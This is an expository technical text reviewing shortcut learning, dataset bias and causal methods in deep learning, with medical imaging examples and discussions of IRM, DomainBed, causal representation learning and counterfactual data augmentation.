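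Causal features are mixed with others in the raw data. Lung opacity, the patient's age and the make of the scanner each affect thousands of pixels, many of them the same, so deleting pixels can't remove one feature and keep the rest. A network has to compute these features from the pixels, and ordinary training doesn't require it to keep them separate. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, by Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, argues that which features a network uses depends on how easily it can extract them as well as on how predictive they are. The paper mentions models that rely more on texture than shape, or more on the background than the object in front of it.

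### Shortcuts as paths that do not carry over

*A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction* (Bellamy, Hernán and Beam, 2022) defines shortcuts among features that a doctor could name. The definition uses the open paths between a feature and the outcome in the causal graph, which are the paths that transmit information according to d-separation.

| Type of feature | Open paths to the outcome | Example for COVID-19 |
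|---|---|---|
| Non-shortcut | All of them also exist where the model will be used | Lung opacity |
| Shortcut | At least one does not | The hospital's watermark on the X-ray |
| Irrelevant | None in the training data | Number of ribs |

The watermark example is based on a 2020 report by DeGrave and co-workers that networks for detecting COVID-19 could rely on such marks. Some hospitals treated more COVID-19 patients than others, so in the graph the infection influences which hospital admits the patient, and the hospital determines the watermark. At a new hospital with a different watermark or none, this path from infection to watermark no longer exists.

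The Gradient's *Shortcuts* describes a pneumonia classifier that identified hospitals almost perfectly, using cues such as a metal token on the scan. If half the images came from a hospital where 30% of patients had pneumonia and half from one where 1% did, a network that recognized only the hospital would have an AUROC of 0.78 on the pooled images but 0.5 within either hospital.

Under this definition, a shortcut can be an effect of the outcome, share a cause with it, or even be one of its causes, like asthma in the pneumonia model that Caruana and colleagues described. Lung opacity is an effect of COVID-19 but is still safe to use.

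Whether a feature is a shortcut also depends on where the model will be used, since the watermark stays informative at the original hospitals. The training data therefore can't show which features are shortcuts. With enough data, a network learns to ignore the number of ribs, but it uses both the opacity and the watermark, and only someone who knows how the images were produced can tell which of the two is the shortcut. Bellamy and colleagues recommend cropping the watermark out before training, but cropping can't remove a scanner's "signature", a pattern invisible to the eye that runs through the whole image.

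The definition is informal, as its authors acknowledge, because it does not specify how much a path can change and still count as the same path. If one hospital takes X-rays earlier in the illness than another, opacity will be a weaker sign of it there, so on a strict reading even opacity would be a shortcut.

### A shortcut in text

MNLI is a large collection of sentence pairs for training models to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote each second sentence to fit one of these relations, and adding a negation is an easy way to write a contradiction. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report in *UNMASK* that the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears as when it doesn't.

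A correlation in the data doesn't prove that a model uses it, so Ravuru and Srivastava test for the correlation and the model's reliance on it separately. A language model proposes surface patterns and writes each one as a small program that returns true or false for any text. The researchers keep the patterns whose correlation with a label also holds in a second part of the data. Another language model then rewrites examples to remove the pattern while preserving the relation between the sentences. If the classifier gives the associated label a lower probability after the rewrite, it was relying on the pattern.

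The older language model BERT relied on nine of ten patterns, and its successor RoBERTa relied on six. The patterns associated with contradiction that misled BERT did not mislead RoBERTa, although both models had learned from the same data. In a sentiment task, the method found patterns in the data but none that the model used. The counts for BERT and RoBERTa may be somewhat high because the rewriting removed all the patterns in a text together, so an effect credited to one pattern may belong to another.

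The researchers also found suspicious patterns in RewardBench2, a set of preferred and rejected chatbot answers used to test reward models, which score such answers. They did not test whether any reward model relies on these patterns.

### Features caused by the disease and features caused by the group

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, describe an image without referring to pixels. Let $Z$ be the patient's true condition, $Y$ the recorded label, which may be wrong, and $A$ the patient's group. They split the image into $X_Z$, the features that the disease causes, and $X_A$, the features that group membership causes. In a photograph of a skin lesion, $X_Z$ might be the lesion and $X_A$ the colour of the surrounding skin. A data set is unbiased if the group features add nothing once we know the disease features:

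$$Y\perp X_A\mid X_Z.$$

This can fail in three basic ways, depending on where the group enters the causal graph. *No Fair Lunch* gives two medical examples of each.

| Source of bias | What differs between groups | A difference to keep | A difference to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | $P(Z\mid A)$ | Alzheimer's disease is more common in old people | Some racial groups have less access to skin clinics, which distorts how common the disease appears |
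| Presentation | $P(X_Z\mid Z,A)$ | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their tissue differs in density | Some places refer patients for ultrasound at a later stage of disease |
| Annotation | $P(Y\mid Z,A)$ | Doctors consider age when they distinguish osteoporosis from similar diseases | A language model extracts diagnoses from reports and makes more mistakes in one language than in another |

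The two examples in each row can produce the same data but need opposite treatment. If the difference is legitimate, ordinary training is appropriate, and it may help to give the model the patient's group as an input. If it isn't, the model should not learn it. Developers can address a difference in prevalence by collecting more data or rebalancing what they have, and a difference in annotation by relabeling the images under one policy. For differences in presentation, *No Fair Lunch* identifies no general remedy except better data.

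Suppose two equally large groups have a certain shadow on their X-rays equally often. Doctors recorded the disease in 60% of the patients with the shadow in group 0 and in 30% of those in group 1. If the shadow is often a harmless scar in group 1, the real risk there may be 30%, and the model should use the group and predict 60% for group 0 and 30% for group 1. If doctors instead miss half of the cases in group 1, the real risk is 60% in both groups, and the model should predict 60% for all patients with the shadow. A model that ignores the group learns to predict 45% for all of them, which is wrong either way.

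Jones and Glocker call this the "no fair lunch" problem, after the "no free lunch" theorem that no learning algorithm is best for every task. Any training set is consistent with opposing causal models, so every method for reducing bias relies on a causal assumption and on an ethical judgement about which differences to keep. In the example, biopsies of patients with the shadow could show which causal model is right, but more images with the same kind of labels would not.

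To apply the framework, a developer asks whether each difference would persist in an unbiased setting where the model might be used. This turns a fairness problem into a distribution shift problem. The framework gives no method for finding $X_Z$ in an image. The features also don't separate as cleanly as they do in the notation, because under a presentation disparity the group influences the disease features themselves.

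### How well networks recognize groups

The group features can only do harm if a network can read them. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, measured this by training networks to predict patients' groups from five sets of medical images. The table gives the AUROC:

| Data set | Sex | Age (under 60 or not) | Race or skin type |
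|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA, eye photographs | 0.642 | 0.812 | |
| HAM10000, skin images | 0.723 | 0.803 | |
| Fitzpatrick17k, skin images | | | 0.891 |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | 0.980 | 0.920 | 0.936 |
| MIMIC, chest X-rays | 0.986 | 0.930 | 0.951 |

To see why this matters, write the probability of a label given an image as a weighted average over groups:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_a P(y\mid x,a)\,P(a\mid x).$$

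If the image reveals the group, one weight is close to 1 and the network learns a separate rule for each group. Otherwise, all groups get the same blend. Suppose the records miss a quarter of the cases in group 1 but none in the other group. For an image with a true risk of 60%, the recorded risk in group 1 is 45%. A network that recognizes the group predicts 45%, which is below a threshold of 50%, so it calls the patient healthy. If it can't recognize the group and the groups are equally large, it predicts 52.5% and correctly calls the patient ill.

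The researchers tested this by labeling a random 25% of the positive cases in one group as negative. For each of the eleven combinations of data set and attribute, they trained ten networks on the altered labels and ten on the original ones, then tested all of them on the original labels. Accuracy did not fall significantly for any combination with an AUROC below 0.9. Above 0.9, accuracy fell for the mislabeled group, and it fell more when the group was easier to recognize. The other group was mostly unharmed, except when the groups were the sexes in MIMIC.

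All the combinations above 0.9 are chest X-rays and all those below are eye or skin images, so the effect of separability in this comparison is hard to distinguish from that of image type or data set size. PAPILA has only a few hundred images, while CheXpert has more than 200,000, and a small drop is easier to detect in a large test set.

Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, avoid most of this problem by varying separability within one collection of mammograms. Their networks had to recognize dense breast tissue. In one group at a time, the researchers changed the label from dense to not dense for 30% of the patients in the second-densest category. The groups were either the makes of the X-ray machine, which a network could recognize perfectly, or random thirds of the images, which it couldn't recognize at all.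 The table shows the share of dense images in the mislabeled group that the network found:

| Mislabeled group | Trained on correct labels | Trained on altered labels, threshold set on correct ones | Trained on altered labels, threshold set on altered ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random third | 91.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% |
| Fujifilm machines (3% of images) | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| Hologic machines (89% of images) | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |

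With a correctly set threshold, the random third was almost unharmed, as the theory predicts. But setting the threshold correctly requires a separate set of correct labels, which hospitals rarely have. Stanley and colleagues chose each threshold so that 10% of the images labeled "not dense" would be false alarms. When some of those labels are wrong, correctly flagged images count as false alarms, so the threshold has to rise to keep the rate at 10%. The random third then lost nine percentage points, as did the other two thirds.

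Comparing groups would not reveal that loss, because it is the same in all of them. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker had concluded from the theory that when groups are hard to recognize, mislabeling one can harm everybody, and group fairness metrics may not detect the harm.

### Why removing group information can be futile

A popular remedy is to train a network so that its internal representation contains no information about the patient's group, as DANN is designed to do. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, argue that this can't improve predictions when the test data have the same distribution as the training data.

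Let $R_0$ be the representation from ordinary training and $R$ the one without group information. Removal is effective if it takes out something that ordinary training would have put in, and harmless if $R$ predicts the label as well as the whole image does:

$$\text{effective: } I_{\text{train}}(A;R_0)>I_{\text{train}}(A;R)=0,\qquad \text{harmless: } I_{\text{test}}(Y;R)=I_{\text{test}}(Y;X_Z,X_A).$$

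Here $I$ is mutual information. The proof that both can't hold takes four steps.

1. Assume that ordinary training uses a feature only if it helps to predict the label. If $R_0$ contains group information that removal would take out, the group features must help in the training data, so $I_{\text{train}}(Y;X_A\mid X_Z)>0$.
2. The group features reveal the group, so $R$ can use only the disease features. It therefore contains at most $I_{\text{test}}(Y;X_Z)$ about the label.
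3. The whole image contains $I_{\text{test}}(Y;X_Z)+I_{\text{test}}(Y;X_A\mid X_Z)$. Removal is harmless only if the second term is zero.
4. If the two distributions are the same, that term would have to be both positive and zero.

In the shadow example, ignoring the group raises the mean squared error against the recorded labels from 0.225 to 0.248 for patients with the shadow. If doctors really miss half of group 1's cases, ignoring the group lowers the error against the true disease from 0.285 to 0.263, but a test set with the same faulty labels would show only the increase.

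Step 2 has an exception, because a network can use the group features to correct the disease features. Suppose the disease is equally common in patients from two scanners, but one scanner makes every image ten units darker. A network could recognize the scanner and add the ten units back. The corrected features would no longer reveal the scanner and would keep all the information about the disease, just as $X+10A$ recovered preparation in the biased test example. If ordinary training had left the scanner identifiable from the representation, removing that information would be effective and harmless. The futility result is more likely to hold for differences in prevalence or annotation, which a network generally can't correct this way.

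Step 1 can fail too. Jones and colleagues concede that a network trained on too little data may use irrelevant group features, and that removing them could then help. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) trained networks on chest X-rays that they had randomly rotated, sheared, shrunk and distorted. The networks then encoded less about patients' demographics, and differences in error rates narrowed by 5% between racial groups, 14% between age groups and 22% between the sexes. Removing irrelevant group features may explain part of this benefit. The narrower gaps don't contradict the proof, which is about the information available for prediction, not equality between groups.

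Jones and colleagues checked the result on the same eleven combinations of data set and attribute. When training and test data came from the same source, removing group information lowered accuracy or left it about the same for both groups in every combination. Accuracy fell most where groups were hardest to recognize, perhaps because the features that indicated the group there were entangled with those that indicated the disease.

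### Tests under distribution shift

Under a shift, the group features may help in training but be useless later, so the proof no longer rules out a benefit. To test this, Jones and colleagues introduced each source of bias into the training data and tested on the unaltered images. They blurred half of group 1's positive images (presentation), deleted half (prevalence) or labeled half as negative (annotation). They trained 660 networks, including the unbiased runs.

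Removing group information improved accuracy for group 1 only when the bias came from blurred images and the groups were easy to recognize. It gave little benefit for the other two sources of bias. Where groups were hard to recognize, it made predictions substantially worse for both groups. Removing group information separately among the sick and the healthy produced the same trends.

The gain with blurred images may depend on how the researchers produced the bias. They blurred only images of sick members of group 1, so blur was a sign of both the group and the disease, and a penalty on group information discourages the network from using it. A real difference in presentation, such as a later stage of disease, would rarely be so easy to separate from the disease. The result for prevalence is more discouraging, because *No Fair Lunch* had suggested that removing group information might be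 appropriate in that case.

More realistic tests are hard to arrange because they require biased training data and unbiased test data, and a developer who had unbiased data could train on it instead. A network that removes information about the group is also not guaranteed to recover $X_Z$, because recovering hidden variables from images requires further assumptions.

### Shortcuts in large pretrained models

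Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network that has already learned general features from a huge collection of images or texts. Despite their size, these models can still rely on shortcuts. *RoentMod* uses a generative model to add signs of one disease to healthy chest X-rays. On these edited images, existing models, including foundation models, often gave higher probabilities for other diseases too. Some of that increase may be reasonable, because lung diseases often occur together.

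Chest drains are a well-known shortcut for detecting a collapsed lung in X-rays. Doctors insert a drain to treat the condition, so a network can recognize treated patients by the tube, but a detector is most useful before treatment. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier network that reached an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. In the paper's own experiments, simple classifiers trained on the representations of MedCLIP, which learned from chest X-rays and radiologists' reports, had a much smaller gap, with 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without.

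MedCLIP may still rely on drains. If every image in a group shows a drain, the drain can't help separate the sick from the healthy within that group, so this comparison can miss much of the model's reliance on it. The drain labels were also unreliable. Three of the five images the researchers inspected showed a drain but were labeled "no drain".

Models that answer written questions about medical images can rely on shortcuts in the text instead of using the image. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) argues that accuracy on the usual benchmarks overstates how much these models reason from the image.

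In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) tested six foundation models for eye photographs and chest X-rays. Sharma removed the directions in each representation that correspond to age and sex, then trained a simple classifier to detect a disease from what remained. AUROC fell by 0.008 to 0.09 in all 12 combinations of model and task.

The classifier may have used age as a substitute for signs of disease, but such a fall could also occur because ageing and glaucoma both change the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Removing signs of age may then also remove signs of glaucoma. Sharma therefore paired each sick patient with a healthy one of the same sex and nearly the same age (only age had to match in PAPILA, which was too small to match on both). Within these pairs, age and sex are almost useless for predicting the diagnosis, so removing them should lower accuracy only if they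 share features with the disease. Removing them lowered accuracy by at most 0.005 more than removing randomly reassigned ages and sexes did.

Sharma concludes that shortcuts best explain all 12 losses. But the test can miss shared features. When Sharma artificially made diseased eyes look older to one model, removing age and sex lowered performance by 0.125 on all patients but by only 0.007 in the matched test, because the classifier recovered most of the lost signal from correlated features.

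Sharma also uses "shortcut" more broadly than Bellamy and colleagues do, to mean any reliance on age that exists because age predicts the disease in the data. In PAPILA, the healthy volunteers are younger than the patients, and that difference may not exist at a clinic. But glaucoma is more common in old people, so some of the association would persist there. The matched test can't determine how much, which is again the problem of opposing causal stories.

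Adapting a model to a task can make it rely more on age without visibly affecting its accuracy. When Sharma fine-tuned the last layers of one model on PAPILA, its AUROC stayed at about 0.83, but the correlation between age and the glaucoma score in healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. On a larger data set where age and glaucoma were only weakly related, the correlation rose only from 0.11 to 0.15.

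Age is also hard to remove completely from a representation. After the removal, simple linear classifiers could no longer tell whether a patient was 60 or older, which usually counts as success, but a small neural network still could. For one model, the network's AUROC was 0.715 after the removal, compared with 0.722 before.

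## Training deep networks to find causal features

If nobody can say which pixels or words are causal, developers can try to train a network to find stable features. They can penalize the network for relying on relations that differ between environments, recover the hidden variables behind the images, or train on edited examples that break a suspected shortcut. They can also turn the images into a table of named variables and use the methods for tables.

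### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant causal prediction tests subsets of columns, which would be hopeless with 50,000 pixels. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) instead trains a network to compute a representation on which the same final classifier is the best one in every training environment. *Invariant Risk Minimization* writes this as

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e,$$

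where $\Phi$ is the representation, $w$ the classifier and $R^e$ the average loss in environment $e$.

Each constraint is a training problem of its own, so this is hard to solve directly. In the practical version, $\Phi$ returns the prediction itself and $w$ is a fixed multiplier of 1. The method then penalizes the network if changing the multiplier would lower the loss in some environment:

$$\min_\Phi\ \sum_e\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big].$$

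In the earlier model $X_1\to Y\to X_2$, $g$ is the strength of the symptom $X_2$. The predictor $(X_1+X_2)/2$ is best at a hospital with $g=1$. At a hospital with $g=0.5$, multiplying all its predictions by 1.14 would lower its error, so the predictor incurs a penalty there. The causal predictor $X_1$ incurs no penalty at any hospital.

The best-known test, Colored MNIST, uses images of handwritten digits, each coloured red or green. The label indicates whether the digit is 5 or higher, but it is deliberately wrong in 25% of cases, so a model that uses only the digit can be right at most 75% of the time. The colour matches the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

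| Model | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM came close to the model that never saw the colours, although nobody had told it that colour was the shortcut.

### How many environments IRM needs

Two training environments were enough for Colored MNIST, but they can be too few even when there is only one symptom. Suppose the training hospitals have $g=1$ and $g=0.5$, and a model predicts from the symptom alone. The best slope is $2g/(1+2g^2)$, which is $2/3$ at both hospitals. The predictor $\tfrac23X_2$ therefore has no penalty, and its average error over the two hospitals is 1. The causal predictor has the same penalty and average error, so the IRM objective is equal for both. But at a new hospital with $g=-1$, the symptom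 predictor has an error of 6, while the causal predictor still has an error of 1. With a third training hospital at any other value of $g$, $X_1$ would be the only useful predictor without a penalty.

The original paper proves that IRM's invariance carries over to new environments if everything is linear and the training environments are numerous and varied enough. For $d$ observed features and a representation of rank $r$, the theorem requires more than $d-r+d/r$ environments. If the features are the pixels of a 224 by 224 X-ray, the rank is 100, and each hospital is one environment, that means more than 50,000 hospitals.

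Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found a lower threshold for the number of training environments IRM needs. In their model, each case has stable features and environmental features, whose relation to the label varies between environments. If the observations are a linear mixture of these features, IRM recovers the stable ones when there are more training environments than environmental features. Otherwise, some predictor that relies on environmental features satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower training loss than the stable predictor.

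The reason is that several unstable features can combine into one that looks stable. Suppose one hospital tends to put a metal token on the X-rays of sick patients and another tends to print a watermark on them. Each mark is informative at only one of the hospitals, but a feature that counts both marks can be equally informative at both. It is useless at a third hospital that uses neither. X-rays may contain hundreds of such features, but even the study that trained 3,456 chest X-ray networks had only six collections of images. Adding more hospitals also doesn't help if they all share the same shortcut. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, a feature can look invariant because it does not vary across the chosen environments.

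When the mixture is nonlinear, as in images, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only stable features in the regions where nearly all the training data lie, and every feature elsewhere. Its penalty is tiny, so it is nearly optimal under IRM's objective. But cases from a sufficiently different environment fall outside those regions, where the predictor behaves like an ordinary one. If the environmental correlations are reversed in the new environment, almost all its predictions can be wrong. The proof shows that the objective permits such a predictor, but not how often training produces one. Similar results hold for several methods that followed IRM, including one that penalizes differences in loss between environments.

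### DomainBed and the record since 2020

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared IRM and seven other methods with ordinary training under equal conditions. Its test suite, DomainBed, had seven image collections, each divided into environments such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one environment at a time, trained on the rest and repeated everything three times, for a total of 45,900 networks.

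The comparison depends on how the researchers choose each method's settings, such as the strength $\lambda$ of the penalty:

| Settings chosen by accuracy on | Ordinary, all seven collections | IRM, all seven | Ordinary, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused images from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| A training environment left out in turn | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
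| The test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

The figures for Colored MNIST are not directly comparable with those of the original experiment, because they average over all three choices of test environment. IRM had a clear advantage on Colored MNIST only when the researchers chose the settings using labelled test-environment data, which a developer would not have. The first rule in the table works against IRM because a network that uses colour is more accurate in the training environments than one that ignores it. On the other six collections, IRM was on average 1.8 points less accurate than ordinary training, even with the last rule.

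No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that ordinary training did so well because they used a larger network than earlier studies, varied the training images more and tuned the settings carefully. The collections also matter, because in all except Colored MNIST the environment changes how the images look but probably not which label an image should have, as when a dog is drawn as a cartoon. *Invariant Risk Minimization* argues that when people assign labels by looking at the images, the relation between image and label is often stable, so ordinary training has a good chance of success.

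IRM is now mainly a baseline for newer methods. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) compares methods on four DomainBed collections. With the same network, ordinary training averaged 59.8% and IRM 52.2%. SAGM, a more recent method, reached 61.9%, but so did ordinary training with a newer type of network. According to *High-Rate Mixout* (2025), combining many separately trained models also outperforms ordinary training on DomainBed, but requires training all of them. Results for text are similar. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a 2021 study of language inference in which IRM added little to ordinary training, and notes that IRM's benefit depends on the amount of data and on how common and strong the shortcut is.

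### Recovering the hidden variables

IRM tries to find stable features without working out what they represent. Causal representation learning has a more ambitious goal, which is to recover the variables that produced the data, such as a patient's disease, age and position in front of the scanner, together with their causal graph. The usual model is

$$X=g(Z_1,\dots,Z_n),$$

where the hidden variables $Z_i$ follow a structural causal model and an unknown function $g$ turns them into pixels. The researcher sees only $X$. If the method worked perfectly, a modeller could treat each recovered variable as a column in a table.

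In 2019, Francesco Locatello and co-workers proved that images alone are not enough for this without further assumptions, even if the hidden variables are independent of one another. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, trace the problem back to a 1999 result by Hyvärinen and Pajunen. Suppose $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent and normal, with mean zero and variance one. Define

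$$W_1=\frac{Z_1+Z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad W_2=\frac{Z_1-Z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

These mixtures are also independent and normal with variance one. Any image that $g$ produces from $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ could equally well come from $W_1$ and $W_2$ through a slightly different function. More images can't show which pair is the true one, because both models predict the same images. The argument extends to other distributions, because we can convert each variable to a normal one, mix them as above and convert back. Locatello's team also trained more than 12,000 models and found that random starts and settings mattered more than the choice of method.

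A second environment can help distinguish the true variables from the mixtures. Suppose $g$ stays the same but the variance of $Z_1$ rises to 4. The true variables are still independent in the new environment, but $W_1$ and $W_2$ now have a covariance of 1.5. A researcher who assumes that the hidden variables are independent in both environments can therefore rule out the mixtures. Not every change in the variances helps, though. If both rise to 4, the mixtures remain independent, so the researcher can't rule them out.

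When the hidden variables influence one another, researchers use the same idea with interventions. An intervention on one variable changes only that variable's mechanism, but in a model built from mixtures it usually changes several at once.

### What the guarantees assume

*Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions needed to recover every variable separately in the results closest to its general nonlinear setting. Each intervention must change exactly one hidden variable and cut it off from its causes. Each variable needs two such interventions that differ enough from each other. The samples must be independent, and the researcher must know the number of hidden variables. Differences between hospitals would rarely meet these conditions, since a new hospital may have older patients, different scanners and different treatment rules all at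 once.

Ng and colleagues allow several variables to change together, and the researcher need not know which ones. Their main theorem instead assumes a particular form of noise and requires many environments. For $n$ hidden variables, the first of its two conditions on the environments requires $2n+m+1$ of them, where $m$ is the number of pairs of hidden variables that stay dependent once all the others are known. A chain of three variables therefore requires nine environments. The theorem recovers the whole causal graph, but some variables may remain mixed with their causes. In the chain from smoking to cancer to a shadow on the X-ray, the recovered "shadow" could be a blend of shadow and cancer.

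Acartürk and colleagues pursue a weaker goal, which is to recover the group of variables that the interventions changed without separating its members. This requires that the group include all its members' direct causes and that the interventions, taken together, be varied enough. For robust prediction, such a method would isolate the part of the data that changes, although the other recovered variables might still contain some of it.

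These methods are more promising for genetics than for hospital data because biologists can intervene on genes directly, but even in genetics the interventions cover little of the system. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?*, describe a widely used data set with about 284 interventions and measurements of some 19,000 genes. Most theorems assume that the interventions reach every hidden variable. When they don't, the recovered "causal" variables can include background activity that no intervention changed. Jiang and colleagues therefore separate out the background, using cells without intervention as a reference, and report better predictions for combinations of interventions that were not in the training data.

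### What happens when the assumptions fail

With real images, nobody knows the true hidden variables, so it's hard to tell whether a method has found them. In *CausalVerse*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025) simulated realistic images and videos with known causal variables. They first tested four methods on three physical scenes, such as a cylinder compressing a spring, without adjusting the data to fit the methods' assumptions. For example, one method needs more camera views than the four available.

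Two common measures show how well the learned variables recover the true ones. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each true variable with a different learned one and averages the strength of the correlations. $R^2$ measures how well the learned variables together predict the true ones. Both equal 1 when recovery is perfect.

| Method | MCC | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient change (uses differences between environments) | 0.58 | 0.91 |
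| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview (uses several views of a scene) | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism sparsity (assumes few causal links) | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Supervised network trained on the true variables | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Three of the methods kept most of the information but did not separate the variables. This is a serious failure for robust prediction, because a modeller can't drop an unstable variable that is spread across all the learned ones. The MCC of the sufficient change method clearly improved when Chen and colleagues supplied enough views. On two video scenes, none of the five methods they tried had an MCC much above 0.25.

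The sufficient change method was also tested on images of people in different rooms, with each room treated as an environment. Incorrect room labels hurt performance more than having only one room. The $R^2$ fell to −6.8, far worse than predicting the average for every image. This matters in practice because a label such as "hospital" may cover several scanners and departments.

Even a high score on such measures can be misleading. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) found this by constructing representations with known flaws. Suppose a method returns $2Z_1+Z_2$ and $Z_1+2Z_2$ instead of $Z_1$ and $Z_2$. Its MCC is 0.89 if the true variables are independent but 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9, although the mixing is the same. In the paper's experiments, the MCC of mixed representations reached 0.97. Age and disease are often correlated in medical data, so this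 problem is likely to arise there.

Having many learned variables also raises the MCC, because some will match a true variable by chance. For pure noise, the expected score grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln m/n}$, where $m$ is the number of learned variables and $n$ the number of samples. With 1,000 variables and 100 samples, that is about 0.37. Another common metric, DCI-D, gave a perfect score to a representation that had lost nine of ten variables. $R^2$ was more reliable in several tests, but it doesn't distinguish separate variables from mixed ones. The low MCCs in CausalVerse are still informative, since these problems mostly inflate the score.

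### Learning which independence to enforce

The three independence conditions that Anthis, Veitch and Wang derived for different causal graphs pose another problem for deep learning, since a developer who doesn't know the graph may enforce the wrong one. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, let the training process choose. With $\Phi(X)$ for the representation and $E$ for the environment, the candidates are

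$$\Phi(X)\perp E\mid Y,\qquad Y\perp E\mid\Phi(X),\qquad \Phi(X)\perp E.$$

At each step, their method measures how strongly the current representation violates each condition. It then gives the most weight to the condition with the smallest violation and trains the network to satisfy it while still predicting the outcome. The idea is that a network can satisfy the right condition without losing useful information, but has to give up accuracy to satisfy a wrong one. The proof assumes that the training environments differ enough to distinguish the three causal graphs.

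The method identified the correct graph in simulated data and did better on Colored MNIST than methods that enforce one fixed condition. But Colored MNIST is a weak test of choosing between conditions, because the digits and their relation to the label are the same in every environment. A network that uses only the digit therefore satisfies all three conditions. On photographs, cartoons and sketches, the method improved accuracy when the researchers kept most of a pretrained network fixed. When they trained the whole network and tested it on photographs, the method did about as well as ordinary training and IRM.

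### Edited images and texts

A developer who already suspects a particular shortcut can attack it more directly. For each training example $x$, the developer makes a copy $x'$ in which only the shortcut or the protected attribute is different, and keeps the label. If the training data consist of equal numbers of originals and copies, a two-valued attribute no longer predicts the label. The developer can also penalize the network for treating the two versions differently:

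$$\ell(f(x),y)+\ell(f(x'),y)+\lambda\,\big(f(x)-f(x')\big)^2.$$

If the edits are right, this enforces counterfactual invariance itself, and the developer doesn't need to know which independence condition would follow from it.

In text, people or language models can make the edits, such as swapping the cuisine in a restaurant review. They can also edit a text to change its label while altering as little else as possible. In 2020, Divyansh Kaushik and co-workers asked people to turn positive film reviews into negative ones and vice versa in this way. The film's genre and the plot summary stay the same in both versions, so they no longer help to predict the sentiment.

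Editing an image follows the three steps for computing a counterfactual. A generative network first infers the hidden details of the original, such as the shape of the patient's ribs. The developer then changes the attribute, and the network produces a new image from the same details. Some projects skip the first step and generate images of invented patients. In *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, Rehman, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator on X-rays with captions that described the findings and often the patient's age and sex. They used it to produce about 84,000 images, 6,000 for each finding. Models trained with these images were more accurate and showed smaller gaps between demographic groups.

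These images are extra data, not counterfactuals, because none shows an existing patient with one attribute changed. Only about 10% came with demographic information. Part of the improvement may therefore come from having more images and equal numbers of each finding.

### When an edit changes too much

A generator learns from data that contain the correlations the developer wants to break. If old patients in the data often have damaged lungs, the generator may add lung damage when it edits an image of a healthy patient to look older. The edited copy then shows signs of disease but is still labeled "healthy".

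In the earlier pneumonia example, 30% of patients have the disease, and a shadow appears on the X-rays of 90% of sick patients and 10% of the others, so a patient without a shadow has a 4.5% risk. If the developer edits every image to change the patient's sex, but the edit also erases the shadow in a third of the images that have one, then 10.5% of the shadowless images in the combined original and edited data are labeled "pneumonia". A classifier trained on this data will overestimate the risk for real patients without a shadow. The penalty makes this worse, because it trains the network to give the same answer whether or not the shadow is there.

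Edits can also change too little. Replacing "he" with "she" in a medical record leaves other signs of the patient's sex, such as a history of prostate surgery, and a network can still use them.

In 2023, Miguel Monteiro and co-workers proposed three checks for image edits. An edit that changes nothing should return the original image, undoing an edit should restore the original, and a separate classifier should recognize the new value of the attribute. An edit that adds age and erases a shadow could pass all three if the shadow comes back when the edit is undone. The developer therefore also has to measure the disease before and after the edit, using a disease classifier that does not itself rely on age.

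Methods still need assumptions even when they train on more environments. *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions* (2026) combines a generator with an invariance penalty like the one in IRM. Its guarantee requires that the relevant causal relation be the same in all environments and that the changes of interest occur often enough in the data. For example, if the training data include very few young patients with a certain disease, the generator has little basis for generating one.

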